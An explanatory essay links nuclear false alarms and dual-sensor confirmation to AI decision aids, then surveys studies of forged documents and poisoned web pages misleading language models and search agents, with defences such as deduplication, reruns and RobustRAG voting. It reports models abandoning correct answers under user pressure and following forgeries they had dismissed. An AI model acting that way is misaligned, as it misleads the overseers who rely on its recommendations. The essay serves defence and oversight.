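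Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the timeline in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), published on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. NORAD reported all clear after about three minutes and assessed the data as false at 2:40. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a higher-level conference at 2:49, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off two minutes later. Hart and Goldwater explain the conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first alarm, by which time real land-based missiles would have landed.

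### Sunlight over Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow because a satellite had reported a US missile launch. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and four more launch alerts followed. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that other operators had registered no missiles, but that the protocol required a decision based on the computer's readout.

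Petrov phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He later put the odds that he was right at 50–50, and he became sure only 23 minutes after the call, when nothing had landed. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so easily. These were good guesses, but he had no reading from another sensor to support them.

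Ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, but at first this was very weak evidence against an attack. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars could give up to 15 minutes' warning and the satellites perhaps 30. For roughly the first 15 minutes, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not the missiles existed, so the lack of a radar detection had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

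High clouds probably caused the false warning by reflecting sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors when the satellite, the sun and an American missile field in Montana were in line. The 28 or 29 checks all examined a signal that began with this reflection, so passing them was much weaker evidence of a launch than passing the same number of independent checks would have been.

Podvig praises Petrov's decision, which is often credited with saving the world, but doubts that it prevented a war (*Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?*, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2022). At least three levels of command above Petrov would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching. Because it follows the Soviet launch procedure, Podvig's account is more convincing than the BBC's, which presents retaliation as almost certain.

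### Why one fault rarely fools both

Dual phenomenology was already many years old in 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater. It works because the two kinds of sensor give false alarms for different reasons. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. Those echoes would not have caused a false alarm on an infrared satellite, which detects burning rocket motors, and bright clouds over Montana would not have caused one on a radar.

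False warnings are common enough for the rule of two kinds of sensor to matter. In the 18 months to June 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or about one every four days, and none of the detections was an attack.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each kind of sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falsely reporting a mass attack in any 15-minute period. A year has about 35,000 such periods, so either kind alone would produce three or four false attacks a year. The chance that both do so in the same period is approximately:

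*chance of a joint false alarm = satellites' chance × radars' chance + chance of a shared fault*

If the sensors share no fault, the chance of this is 1 in 100 million, or about once in 2,900 years. A forger who controls only the satellite channel also fails, however realistic the forgery, because the radars still detect no missiles.

Now suppose that both sets of readings pass through one computer, which has a one in a million chance of falsely showing an attack in both. Joint false alarms would then occur about once in 28 years, and better satellites would hardly change that rate because nearly all of the alarms would come from the computer.

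In 1979 the command posts' screens showed the same false attack because NORAD's computer supplied them all. Direct lines from the sensors kept this agreement from being mistaken for confirmation. The overseer of an AI decision aid likewise needs a way to see a sensor's readings without going through the aid.

The military's repairs followed this logic. It gave NORAD a display of what it was sending to others and changed the line check so that it no longer looked like an attack warning. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a separate test centre, which was installed for $16 million to keep test data out of the live system. Under new rules described in NORAD's talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC would wait for NORAD to express confidence in a warning, or for direct sensor data, before preparing its forces.

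### When both sensors are right and the conclusion is wrong

An adversary can trigger both kinds of sensor by launching a real missile. On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines near the Kuril Islands fired four missiles for training. One seemed to be heading for the United States, and senior officers held a threat conference. Satellites and radars can both confirm such a launch without showing what the missile carries or why someone fired it.

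Coincidence can do the same. Wright points out that the 1979 alarm would have been much more serious if the radars had happened to detect an unrelated launch.

The other route is to break into both channels. If the forger breaks into only one, the overseer can see that the sensors disagree but, as with two sources for a ship's position, can't tell from that alone which is false. The rule therefore needs a default for disagreements, and treating them as "not confirmed" is safer when the response would be nuclear. But that default gives a real attacker a reason to silence one kind of sensor first. Hart and Goldwater raised a related concern when they asked whether crews who handled the false data well in June could have recognised a real attack that followed it.

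### Too few minutes for a second opinion

On 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes being on the conference call and wondering how to use the four or five minutes left. The duty officer considered alerting the most senior officials, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

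Odom, a military aide at the White House, noted that staff could have connected the president instantly, but could have given him only data "on which no confident decision could have been made". Even with a faster phone line, the president would still have to wait for data from the second sensor.

A rough timetable shows the difficulty. The six minutes for assessment is Brown's figure from 1979, and the other times are assumptions consistent with the warning times above.

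| Minutes after launch | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite reports | 1 | 1 |
| Radar reports | 15 | 4 |
| Six-minute assessment ends | 21 | 10 |
| Missile lands | 30 | 10 |
| Time left to decide | 9 | 0 |

One answer is to take only reversible steps while waiting. Starting their engines protected the bombers from a possible attack without sending them anywhere, and Hart and Goldwater call it prudent. But the other side may detect the preparations and take them as evidence of an attack. According to the National Security Archive, a US defence official could not promise reporters that an American alert wouldn't start a chain reaction with Soviet warning crews.

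Another answer is to give up the option of launching before the missiles land. Wright argues that the United States could do this because its submarines would survive to retaliate. This would leave more time to check the warning, though the command system would also have to survive the first explosions.

A country may also lack a working second kind of sensor. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* lists a March 2025 report that Russia seemed to be down to three early-warning satellites, and a December 2025 report that the satellite part of its system was "not in good shape". If the satellites failed, Russia would have only radar, with less warning and no infrared reading to compare with the radar's.

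### What AI could add to a warning system, and what it could hide

The strongest argument for letting AI combine data from several sensors is that software could easily have found many of the clues that these alarms were false. It could have detected at once that three command posts were being shown different attacks, or that 220 missiles had supposedly landed without any report of an explosion. It could also have calculated that the sun was directly behind a missile field from the satellite's position, which nobody in Petrov's bunker was likely to work out while a siren was sounding.

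Software is most reliable at finding faults its designers anticipated. After the alarm of 3 June 1980, engineers added a program to recognise the error if it recurred. A similar error appeared on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and the program did not immediately identify it. SAC's crews started their engines again. A modern model should recognise a wider range of faults than that program could, but its training data contains no real attacks, so developers would have to test it largely on simulations.

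Fusion can also hide a disagreement. Suppose a system averages its sensors' scores. If the satellites give a 99% chance of attack and the radars 1%, the screen shows 50%. It also shows 50% if both give 50%. In the first case, one kind of sensor is probably faulty, deceived or not yet able to detect the missiles, while in the second the overseer needs more data. A better system would avoid a plain average, but any single score leaves out some of this information.

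Podvig asks readers to imagine the 1980 display replaced by an assessment from a sophisticated AI. Calling NORAD might not settle the matter if nobody there knew how the system had produced the assessment. Podvig also cautions against blaming the technology alone. In 1980 the officers could see that the sensors were detecting nothing, yet they still gave a lot of weight to random numbers because their procedures required them to respond. Displaying the sensor readings separately is therefore necessary but not enough. Podvig suggests that the checklist should also have included an option like "I don't trust this thing".

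These arguments are compatible if the AI looks for contradictions but has no power to resolve them. It could tell the overseer that the satellites report 200 launches and that the radars should have detected them four minutes ago but have not. The overseer could then check each part with the people running the sensors.

### A fake that reaches the leader first

A forger may not need to tamper with the warning system. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded to a made-up news story about an Israeli nuclear threat by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. That story was only text, and a deepfake video of a president announcing an attack could be more persuasive. An American special operations leader had good reason to warn in August 2026 that AI-enabled deception makes a large conflict more likely.

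A fake video of this kind works by changing what a leader believes before a missile warning arrives. Suppose the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A leader who thought the chance of an attack that night was one in a million should raise that estimate to about one in 1,000 after the warning. If the fake video had already raised the estimate to one in 1,000, the same warning would raise it to about one in two.

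Tension between governments can also make a leader expect an attack, even when nobody has forged any evidence. Wright credits the low tension of November 1979 with making officers sceptical of the warning from the beginning. Tension rose weeks later, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. A second kind of sensor still helps, because a video can't make a radar detect a missile. But when there is no time to check a second sensor, the leader's earlier belief about whether an attack was likely matters much more. Staff should therefore tell the leader which evidence of an attack came from sensors and which came from videos or messages, and phone the other government if there is time.

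### What governments have promised

The most relevant written commitment is from 2022, when the United States, Britain and France told the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. That year's US Nuclear Posture Review contains a similar commitment. Both are policy statements, not treaty obligations with inspections.

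Other commitments were first made orally. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, told reporters that AI should not be involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published an account of the conversation, but the two leaders did not sign a joint text.

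The word "informing" makes the 2022 commitment broader than the one from Lima, because it covers the analysis that reaches a leader as well as the final order. A president who decides alone, based on a single score from an AI, would keep the Lima promise. The 2022 wording requires people to be involved earlier, but doesn't require that they can see the satellite and radar readings separately.

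## Forged documents put before language models

The made-up story that prompted Pakistan's defence minister to mention his country's nuclear weapons was only text. Decision aids built on language models process a lot of text, including intelligence reports, port papers, medical letters and news. Crews can check a false missile track against a radar reading, but a forged document is often about something no sensor measures, such as who gave an order.

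In 2026 experiments, models rated false claims as much more believable when fabricated evidence accompanied them. Some models adopted a forged document's conclusion even after pointing out that the document proved nothing. The best-supported defences change what the model reads, which works better than asking it to be suspicious.

### How a retrieved document becomes an answer

A language model is trained on a fixed body of text, so it lacks information about more recent events. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the missing information. A search program takes the user's question and picks the most relevant passages, often about ten, from the web or a private archive. The system gives the model the question, the passages, and an instruction to answer from the passages. The model then writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and everything it was given can influence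 each choice.

Giving a document to a language model does not establish who wrote it. The model receives the letterhead, date and reference number as text, which a forger can also type. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing authenticates the claim.

A model's training offers some protection against forged documents, so it will usually reject a passage that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But organisations use retrieval to supply information missing from that training, so documents must be able to override what the model learned. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with false claims about familiar facts and with genuine changes to such facts. Without any report, the model accepted 6% of each. With three differently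 worded reports, it accepted 31% of the false claims and 41% of the genuine changes. When the claims concerned invented people, about whom the training data contained nothing, all four models in the study accepted false and true claims at nearly the same rates.

A forgery about a recent or secret event resembles those claims about invented people. The model can check whether the dates agree and whether the story fits the other documents, but a fluent, consistent forgery passes both checks. Genuine documents may do worse on them, because honest witnesses disagree about times and numbers.

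### False claims with fabricated support

The largest test of this weakness is MISBELIEF, from January 2026. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims on eight subjects, including health and sport. A third of the claims were plainly false, a third mixed true context with false details, and the hardest third stayed close to the original article but distorted its conclusion. They then had the model fabricate evidence for each claim.

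They asked seven models, including Qwen-turbo with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, to rate each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table gives some of the ratings for the hardest claims. Its last two columns show the effect of a warning the team proposed as a defence.

| Model | No support | Fabricated support | With a warning from GPT-4.1 | With a warning from Qwen2.5-72B |
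|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.45 |

Wan and colleagues report that belief rose by 93% on average, but that percentage depends on the scale starting at 1. If the same scale ran from 0 to 4, GPT-5's rise on the hardest claims would be 210% instead of about 102%. The ratings themselves are clearer. On those claims, GPT-5 moved almost two points out of a possible four, from disbelief to belief.

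The quality of the support mattered more than its quantity. Rough support lowered GPT-5's rating of the hardest claims from 1.94 to 1.72, while polished support doubled it. A single polished item raised GPT-5's belief by 85%.

Reasoning didn't help either. Qwen-turbo's ratings were 23% higher with reasoning on than with it off. Wan and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reason builds on whatever premises it receives. That is plausible, but they made the comparison on only one model.

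The team also gave the models 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated. Fabricated support changed 29% of GPT-5's answers, often from cautious advice to riskier advice, and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's. The paper's introduction describes the whole 29% as shifts to riskier advice, but in the detailed results that figure includes every change.

Some of the rise in the models' belief is reasonable. A person who reads several consistent articles supporting a claim should normally believe it more, and human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible. The main experiments used only false claims, so they can't show whether genuine evidence would have raised the models' belief further. This is a fair defence of the models, but it doesn't help the overseer much, because a recommendation can follow reasonably from the documents and still be wrong.

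### A warning about intent

Wan and colleagues propose a defence in which a second model reads the evidence before the first model rates the claim. The second model describes what the evidence seems intended to make the reader believe and how, for example by selective quotation. The system puts this description in front of the evidence for the first model to read. The defence doesn't try to establish whether the evidence is true.

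Warnings reduced belief in every combination of models the team tried. Those from GPT-4.1 cut it by 31.8% on average, but GPT-4.1 had also written the fabrications, and an overseer can't expect to have access to the forger's own model. Warnings from Qwen2.5-72B, which had no part in the forgery, cut belief by 11%. After those warnings, GPT-5 still leaned toward believing the hardest claims, rating them 3.51.

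A bigger doubt is whether the second model detects deception at all. To show that intent is recognisable, the team asked GPT-5 whether each fabricated item supported or opposed its claim, and GPT-5 classed about 99% as support. But honest evidence also supports the claim it is offered for, so this result doesn't show that the model can recognise an intent to deceive. The main tests applied the warning only to fabrications, so a warning that made the model distrust everything would have looked just as successful.

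Before using such a step, an organisation should test it on documents it knows to be genuine, since most incoming reports will be genuine too.

### A forged prescription

*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, October 2026) tested four small open models with a forged picture of a document. The models answered 400 yes/no questions about real medical scans. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite answer for up to ten turns. In half of the conversations, the user also attached a made-up prescription whose diagnosis line gave the wrong answer. The scan remained available to the model throughout.

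When nobody had told the models that documents might be synthetic, they abandoned 5,195 of 6,488 correct answers (80.1%). This figure combines conversations with and without the prescription, so it mainly measures how readily the models abandon a correct answer when a user insists. Across all the conversations, about two-thirds of the reversals came at the first objection.

The prescription itself had opposite effects on different models. With one script, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned 45.9% of its correct answers without the prescription and 89.6% with it. With another script, the prescription lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 77.7% to 50.9%. In eight of the 12 comparisons, it made no statistically clear difference, partly because one model abandoned its correct answers almost every time with or without it.

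Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the prescription made Qwen3-VL-8B re-examine the scan. Their evidence is that when the model's first answer was wrong and the user agreed with it, the model corrected itself 70% of the time with the prescription and 47% without it. But the user was wrong in every conversation, so a model that had only become more inclined to contradict the user would show the same pattern.

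The most useful result for an overseer is that models often dismissed the prescription as evidence but later switched to the wrong answer anyway. In 915 conversations, a model dismissed the prescription while still giving the correct answer, and in 362 of these (40%) it later switched. The share was 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Sometimes the dismissal and the switch came in the same reply. In one such reply, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the prescription's answer while explaining that the prescription didn't override the scan, "which clearly shows both kidneys".

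Telling the models in advance that the documents were synthetic also had mixed results. It cut Qwen3-VL-8B's reversal rate from 77.8% to 47.3% with one script and no prescription, but raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 89.4% to 99.6% with another script and the prescription.

The four models have at most eight billion parameters each, and larger ones may be harder to mislead. But the prescription was crude, with placeholder names, and a realistic one could be harder to dismiss. Either way, an overseer who reads "this document appears unreliable" in a decision aid's output shouldn't assume that the document had no effect on the recommendation.

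### Newer models that can search

A model that can search the web to check a claim can still be misled by fabricated pages. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and put fake reviews and rankings of it online. Several chatbots then recommended it.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten AI agents against that kind of deception. They mixed 770 forged pages about invented brands with 72,039 real ones. They presented the same false claims in three ways: as bare assertions, within ordinary-looking guides and reviews, and with apparent corroboration such as ratings and certificates. Each agent could search and open pages for up to ten rounds before making a recommendation.

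Agents that searched and chose their own pages recommended the fakes less often than models that received all the text at once. But they weren't consistently better at recognising which evidence was forged, and apparent corroboration made recognition worse. Prompting the agents to be cautious made them check more, but those that had already adopted a false claim rarely dropped it after checking.

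*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (October 2026) tests ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, on 540 fabricated claims that range from highly plausible to impossible. One agent spreads the claims, and five honest agents can search a simulated web. Showing the honest agents ten search results instead of three barely changed their acceptance of the claims. This may be because the web's background pages never mentioned the fabricated people and things, so extra results were unlikely to contradict the claims.

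Tests with a fixed set of forgeries can also make a defence look better than it is. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* that the accuracy of several 2026 models falls when forgeries adapt.

There is little evidence from intelligence work itself, so shopping and medical questions have to stand in for the cases that matter most here. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had tested agents only in conditions where nobody was trying to deceive them. Most of the studies dealt with collecting and analysing material, and few with verifying it. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that models should collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for verifying it.

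### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute over false text reaching chatbots concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to each chatbot in three ways, and about a third of the 450 answers repeated the falsehood. NewsGuard concluded that the network was feeding propaganda to chatbots by publishing an enormous amount of it.

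Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They asked four chatbots their own questions and found that about 5% of the answers repeated false claims and 8% referred to the network's sites. The references appeared mainly in answers on subjects that few reliable outlets had covered. They therefore blamed "data voids", meaning questions on which a search finds little else, and saw little sign that the network had manipulated the models generally.

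The two results conflict less than they seem to, because NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already promoting, and some of its questions presupposed the falsehood or asked for an article based on it. NewsGuard also sells its ratings to technology companies, so it benefits from concern about the problem. Alyukov and colleagues' figure is probably closer to what an ordinary user would encounter.

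Unlike ordinary users, intelligence analysts often ask about a minor official, a single ship or an event from that morning, topics on which there are few other sources. Nobody else had written about the Apollo-9 either, because the product didn't exist. A decision aid should therefore show how many separate publishers cover a point and clearly flag when there is only one.

### Ten security professionals

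People may be no better than language models at spotting forged documents when they have only the text to go on. Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, showed ten security professionals a mixture of genuine and machine-written threat reports, which describe hackers' methods and the software flaws they use. The participants had 15 years' experience on average. They accepted as true 220 of 280 fakes and 206 of 280 genuine reports.

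The likelihood ratio of an expert's approval follows directly:

*chance of approving a genuine report / chance of approving a fake = (206 / 280) / (220 / 280) ≈ 0.94*

That is so close to 1 that an overseer would learn almost nothing from an expert's approval. Overall, 47.5% of the judgements were right. Ranade and colleagues also give the accuracy as 36.8%, but that figure doesn't match their counts.

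The fakes came from a version of GPT-2, a very small model by today's standards. The fakes that participants caught tended to contain clumsy language, which current models rarely produce. The sample of ten people was also small, and the experiment tested only written text, not the separate skill of spotting an altered picture of a document.

The study's participants weren't allowed to look anything up. One fake described APT41, a Chinese hacking group, as Russian. Another named the wrong version of a website plug-in and the wrong kind of flaw, and anyone could have checked both against the public register of software vulnerabilities. The study is strong evidence that experienced readers can't tell whether a report is genuine just by reading it, but it doesn't show how well they would do if they could look up its claims.

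Ranade and colleagues also fed a fake threat report to software that converts such reports into a searchable database. The database then linked false attack methods to the SolarWinds hack, a real breach, and returned them in answer to queries. An analyst using the database would see only the false entry, not any odd sentence in the report that might have raised suspicion. Unless each entry keeps a link to its source report, deleting the report won't remove the error.

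### Confirming with the issuer and finding the first source

The most direct way to check a document is to ask its supposed issuer or look it up in the issuer's register. A pharmacist can telephone the doctor named on a prescription, and a port can confirm a certificate's number. This works however well the forger writes. The evidence for it is mostly indirect. For example, the threat reports contained errors that a public register would have exposed. The overseer has to find the telephone number or register independently, because a forger can print a false one on the document.

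Checking a document with its issuer doesn't help when the issuer would give the same answer whether or not the document was genuine. A ministry would probably deny an embarrassing memo either way, so its denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Registers can also be wrong, as the target database was at Minab.

When a claim arrives second-hand, the overseer first has to find out who originally made it. The citations in an AI's answer are only a partial guide. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes chatbots' answers as a mixture of material from the pages they cite, search results they don't cite, and apparently the model's own memory. An overseer who opens every cited page could still miss the page a claim came from. The decision aid should therefore keep a list of everything it retrieved, including what it didn't cite.

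Software can do some of the tracing. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows from the Islamic study of hadith, in which scholars judge a saying by the chain of people who passed it on. Its system records the chain behind each claim and gives a weakly supported claim more credit only if a separate chain confirms it. It correctly gave no extra credit in eight control cases, including one where two chains shared an original source. Eight cases is a small test, and the system can judge only the chains that someone has recorded. To catch a forger who invents a plausible chain, someone would have to ask the people named in it.

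### Counting copies once

Tracing reports to their origin often shows that many of them are copies of a single report. Metales and colleagues examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The true share is higher because the sample included only about 28% of the collection and so left out many articles' near-copies.

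Their software breaks the start of each article into overlapping runs of five words and compares the runs:

*similarity = runs found in both articles / runs found in either*

If two articles have 400 runs each and share 300, they have 500 different runs between them. Their similarity is 300 / 500 = 0.6, the level at which the software treats them as copies.

Copies of a report add almost no evidence, just as a second satellite image adds nothing if the same forger controls both channels. Some models still treat copies as confirmation. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of lies about invented people after one report, but 71% after three identical reports under different outlets' names. Acceptance by phi4, a larger model, rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the lies after a single report, so its rate could not rise much.

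Metales and colleagues then added a note that the three reports were reprints of one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of the lies dropped from 76% to zero, but phi4 still accepted 82% of them and Llama 74%. Removing the copies before the model reads anything is more dependable. In a test with 15,084 real articles carrying inserted claims, showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies cut the share of lies it accepted from at least 57% to 9%. Its acceptance of true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama's fell by 10 points, which could matter if the missed claims were warnings.

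Comparing words fails to detect copies that have been reworded. When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, the software missed every rewrite. A second test checks for names of people, places and organisations that the earlier report lacked, since a report with no new names probably adds no new information. It separated the machine-made rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but recognised only 17% of ordinary news stories that came from a shared source. Neither test can detect outlets that agree on a lie without copying each other.

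The number of groups the software finds is therefore best read as the maximum number of real sources. The overseer learns something important if the software reduces 30 articles to one group, but ten groups may still come from only two or three real sources.

### Running the analysis again without the document

An overseer who can't tell whether a document is genuine can still check whether it affects the model's answer. MISBELIEF in effect tested this check on a large scale by comparing each model's ratings with and without the fabricated support. Removing that support would lower GPT-5's average rating for the hardest claims from 3.91 back to 1.94.

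The overseer should run the new analysis in a fresh session, without the document or any summaries or notes that drew on it. Telling the model to disregard the document isn't enough, because the models in Ahmed and colleagues' study often dismissed the prescription and then followed it.

Removing one document at a time can be misleading when several share a source. Suppose a decision aid recommends stopping a ship based on a cargo list, a port certificate and three news reports from the same agency.

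| What the model reads | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| All five documents | Stop the ship |
| All except the cargo list | Stop the ship |
| All except the port certificate | Stop the ship |
| All except one of the news reports | Stop the ship |
| Only the cargo list and the certificate | Let it pass |

The recommendation depends entirely on one agency, but someone who removed only one document at a time would conclude that no document was essential. Reviewers should therefore group copies first, then leave out a whole group in each rerun.

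A model may also give different answers to the same prompt. To account for this, Ahmed and colleagues asked their opening questions six times and confirmed their main results on the questions that a model got right every time. An overseer can repeat the analysis a few times with and without the document before giving much weight to a difference.

If rerunning the model without a document changes its recommendation, the document was decisive, but it may still be genuine. The overseer can use this result to decide which issuer to call first. An unchanged recommendation is reassuring only if the false claim hasn't reached the model another way, such as through its training data. A rerun can't remove a claim the model learned in training.

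### Isolating documents and combining the answers

A system can also limit each document's influence from the start. In ordinary retrieval the model reads all the passages together, so one forged passage can affect how it uses the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question separately from each passage or small group of passages and then combines the answers.

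For multiple-choice questions, the system combines the answers by vote. Suppose it retrieves ten reports on whether a bridge is open, and an attacker can replace two of them. Of the eight genuine reports that remain, five lead to "open", two to "closed" and one to no answer. The two forgeries can raise "closed" to at most four votes, so "open" wins whatever they contain.

Written answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG collects the keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough of them. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages again. A keyword counts only once per answer, so repeating a false name 50 times in one forged passage adds at most one to its count.

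Xiang and colleagues could then prove, for some questions, that no forged passage would change a right answer to a wrong one, even if the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. On a set of questions about recent news, with one passage in ten forged, the keyword version of the defence, used with a small Mistral model, had this guarantee for 38% of questions. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval, which had no guarantee for any question. The guarantee did not cover the other 33% that it answered correctly, so a forgery might have changed those answers. In trials with two known kinds of attack, the defence reduced the success rate from over 90% in the worst cases to 15% or less.

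Calculating the guarantee requires the correct answer and a set of genuine passages, so overseers can use it to grade a system on test questions but not to certify its answer to a live one. For a live question, they can still check how many passages support each answer. If seven of ten passages support "open", two support "closed" and at most two of the ten are forged, then at least five genuine passages support "open" and at most two support "closed".

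The method fails when forged passages match or outnumber the useful genuine ones. With five of ten passages forged, no guarantee remained. Far fewer forgeries can be enough, because genuine passages that don't address the question aren't counted in the vote. If eight of ten passages are irrelevant and one is useful, a single forgery produces a tie. A data void creates the same situation, so the guarantee is weakest on the obscure subjects where chatbots were most likely to cite the Pravda sites.

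Copies can also defeat the voting. If six newspapers have reprinted one forged report, the system counts six votes, so it should group copies before voting. Questions that need several documents are difficult too. If one report gives a ship's name and another gives its cargo, a model that reads them separately may answer "I don't know" to both. Xiang and colleagues left such questions to future work and suggested splitting them into simpler ones. This limitation is serious because much intelligence analysis consists of joining facts from separate documents.

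Later methods relax some of these limits. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each document, then uses software to find which answers contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and prefers higher-ranked documents if two sets are the same size. The paper's proof covers cases where at most a fifth of the documents are forged and the software rarely errs. If the software never erred, the proof would cover cases where less than half of the documents are forged.

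The proof also depends on genuine documents seldom contradicting each other, but in the first hours after an attack they often do. Five genuine early reports might give five different death tolls, while three forged ones agree. The three forgeries would then be the largest set without a contradiction.

Shen and colleagues trust search rankings because search companies have spent decades making the top results hard to manipulate. In an earlier paper, Xiang and colleagues refused to rely on rankings because they considered them open to manipulation. Three researchers worked on both papers. Trusting the rankings is reasonable for a major search engine, but a private archive has usually had no such protection, so it is safer not to rely on its rankings.

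Two further methods come with proofs. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues) combines retrieved texts in a way meant to hold up better when the model knows little about the subject. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes documents that look unusual in another model's internal representation of them, and its guarantee requires most of the documents to be genuine. As with the ships' sensors, someone still has to estimate how many of the sources could be false, and when only one publisher covers a subject, the cautious estimate is all of them.

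## Tests of human overseers: intelligence analysts and army cadets

Software can group copies and limit how much any one document counts, but a person still has to accept or reject the recommendation. Researchers have tested people's ability to spot fabricated evidence mostly with pictures. When about half the pictures are fake, people usually classify 60% to 75% of the whole set correctly, but on images from the best recent generators they do little better than guessing.

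### A half-hour lesson for intelligence analysts

Kamali and colleagues tested 32 US government intelligence analysts in 2024 and published the results in June 2026. Each analyst judged 40 pictures of people as real or AI-generated, took a half-hour lesson, and then judged 40 different pictures. They could zoom in and take as long as they liked, and they averaged 27 seconds a picture. The analysts made 2,544 judgements in total.

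The lesson used 50 AI-generated pictures and seven real ones. It covered misshapen bodies, waxy or over-polished textures, objects that couldn't work, wrong shadows and reflections, and scenes that made no cultural sense. After the lesson, one analyst explained a verdict by pointing out that a chair seat was floating.

If the later pictures happened to be easier, accuracy would rise even after a useless lesson. The researchers therefore split the pictures into two sets. About half the analysts saw set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the rest saw them in the opposite order. Comparing the same set with and without the lesson removes the effect of difficulty. The published estimates give these results:

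| Pictures | Correct without the lesson | Correct after the lesson | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% | 6 |
| Set B | 68% | 73% | 5 |
| Real pictures, average of both sets | 64% | 67% | 3 |
| AI-generated pictures, average of both sets | 77.5% | 85.5% | 8 |

Kamali and colleagues, by contrast, report that accuracy rose 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). They attribute most of the gain to real pictures, where they report a rise of 14.2 points (0.7 to 27.7). That would be welcome, because earlier courses had mostly taught people to distrust everything, including real photographs.

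But the 9 points come from the wrong comparison. Analysts who saw set A first went from 72% to 73%, while those who saw set B first went from 68% to 78%. The 9 points are the difference between these gains of 1 and 10 points. Since both groups took the lesson, subtracting one gain from the other cancels its effect, and the result mostly reflects set A being easier. The average of the two gains, about 5.5 points, is a better estimate of the lesson's effect.

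Other results in the paper fit the smaller figure. The reported gains were 9.2 points for analysts with no forensics experience, 5.4 for those with less than a year and 2.0 for those with more than a year, which also average about 5.5. A separate analysis found that analysts became better at telling the two kinds of picture apart (p = 0.003) and, if anything, slightly more inclined to call a picture AI-generated. The headline method also gives an impossible result for portraits, where a gain of 39.8 points on a starting accuracy of 69.3% would bring accuracy to about 109%.

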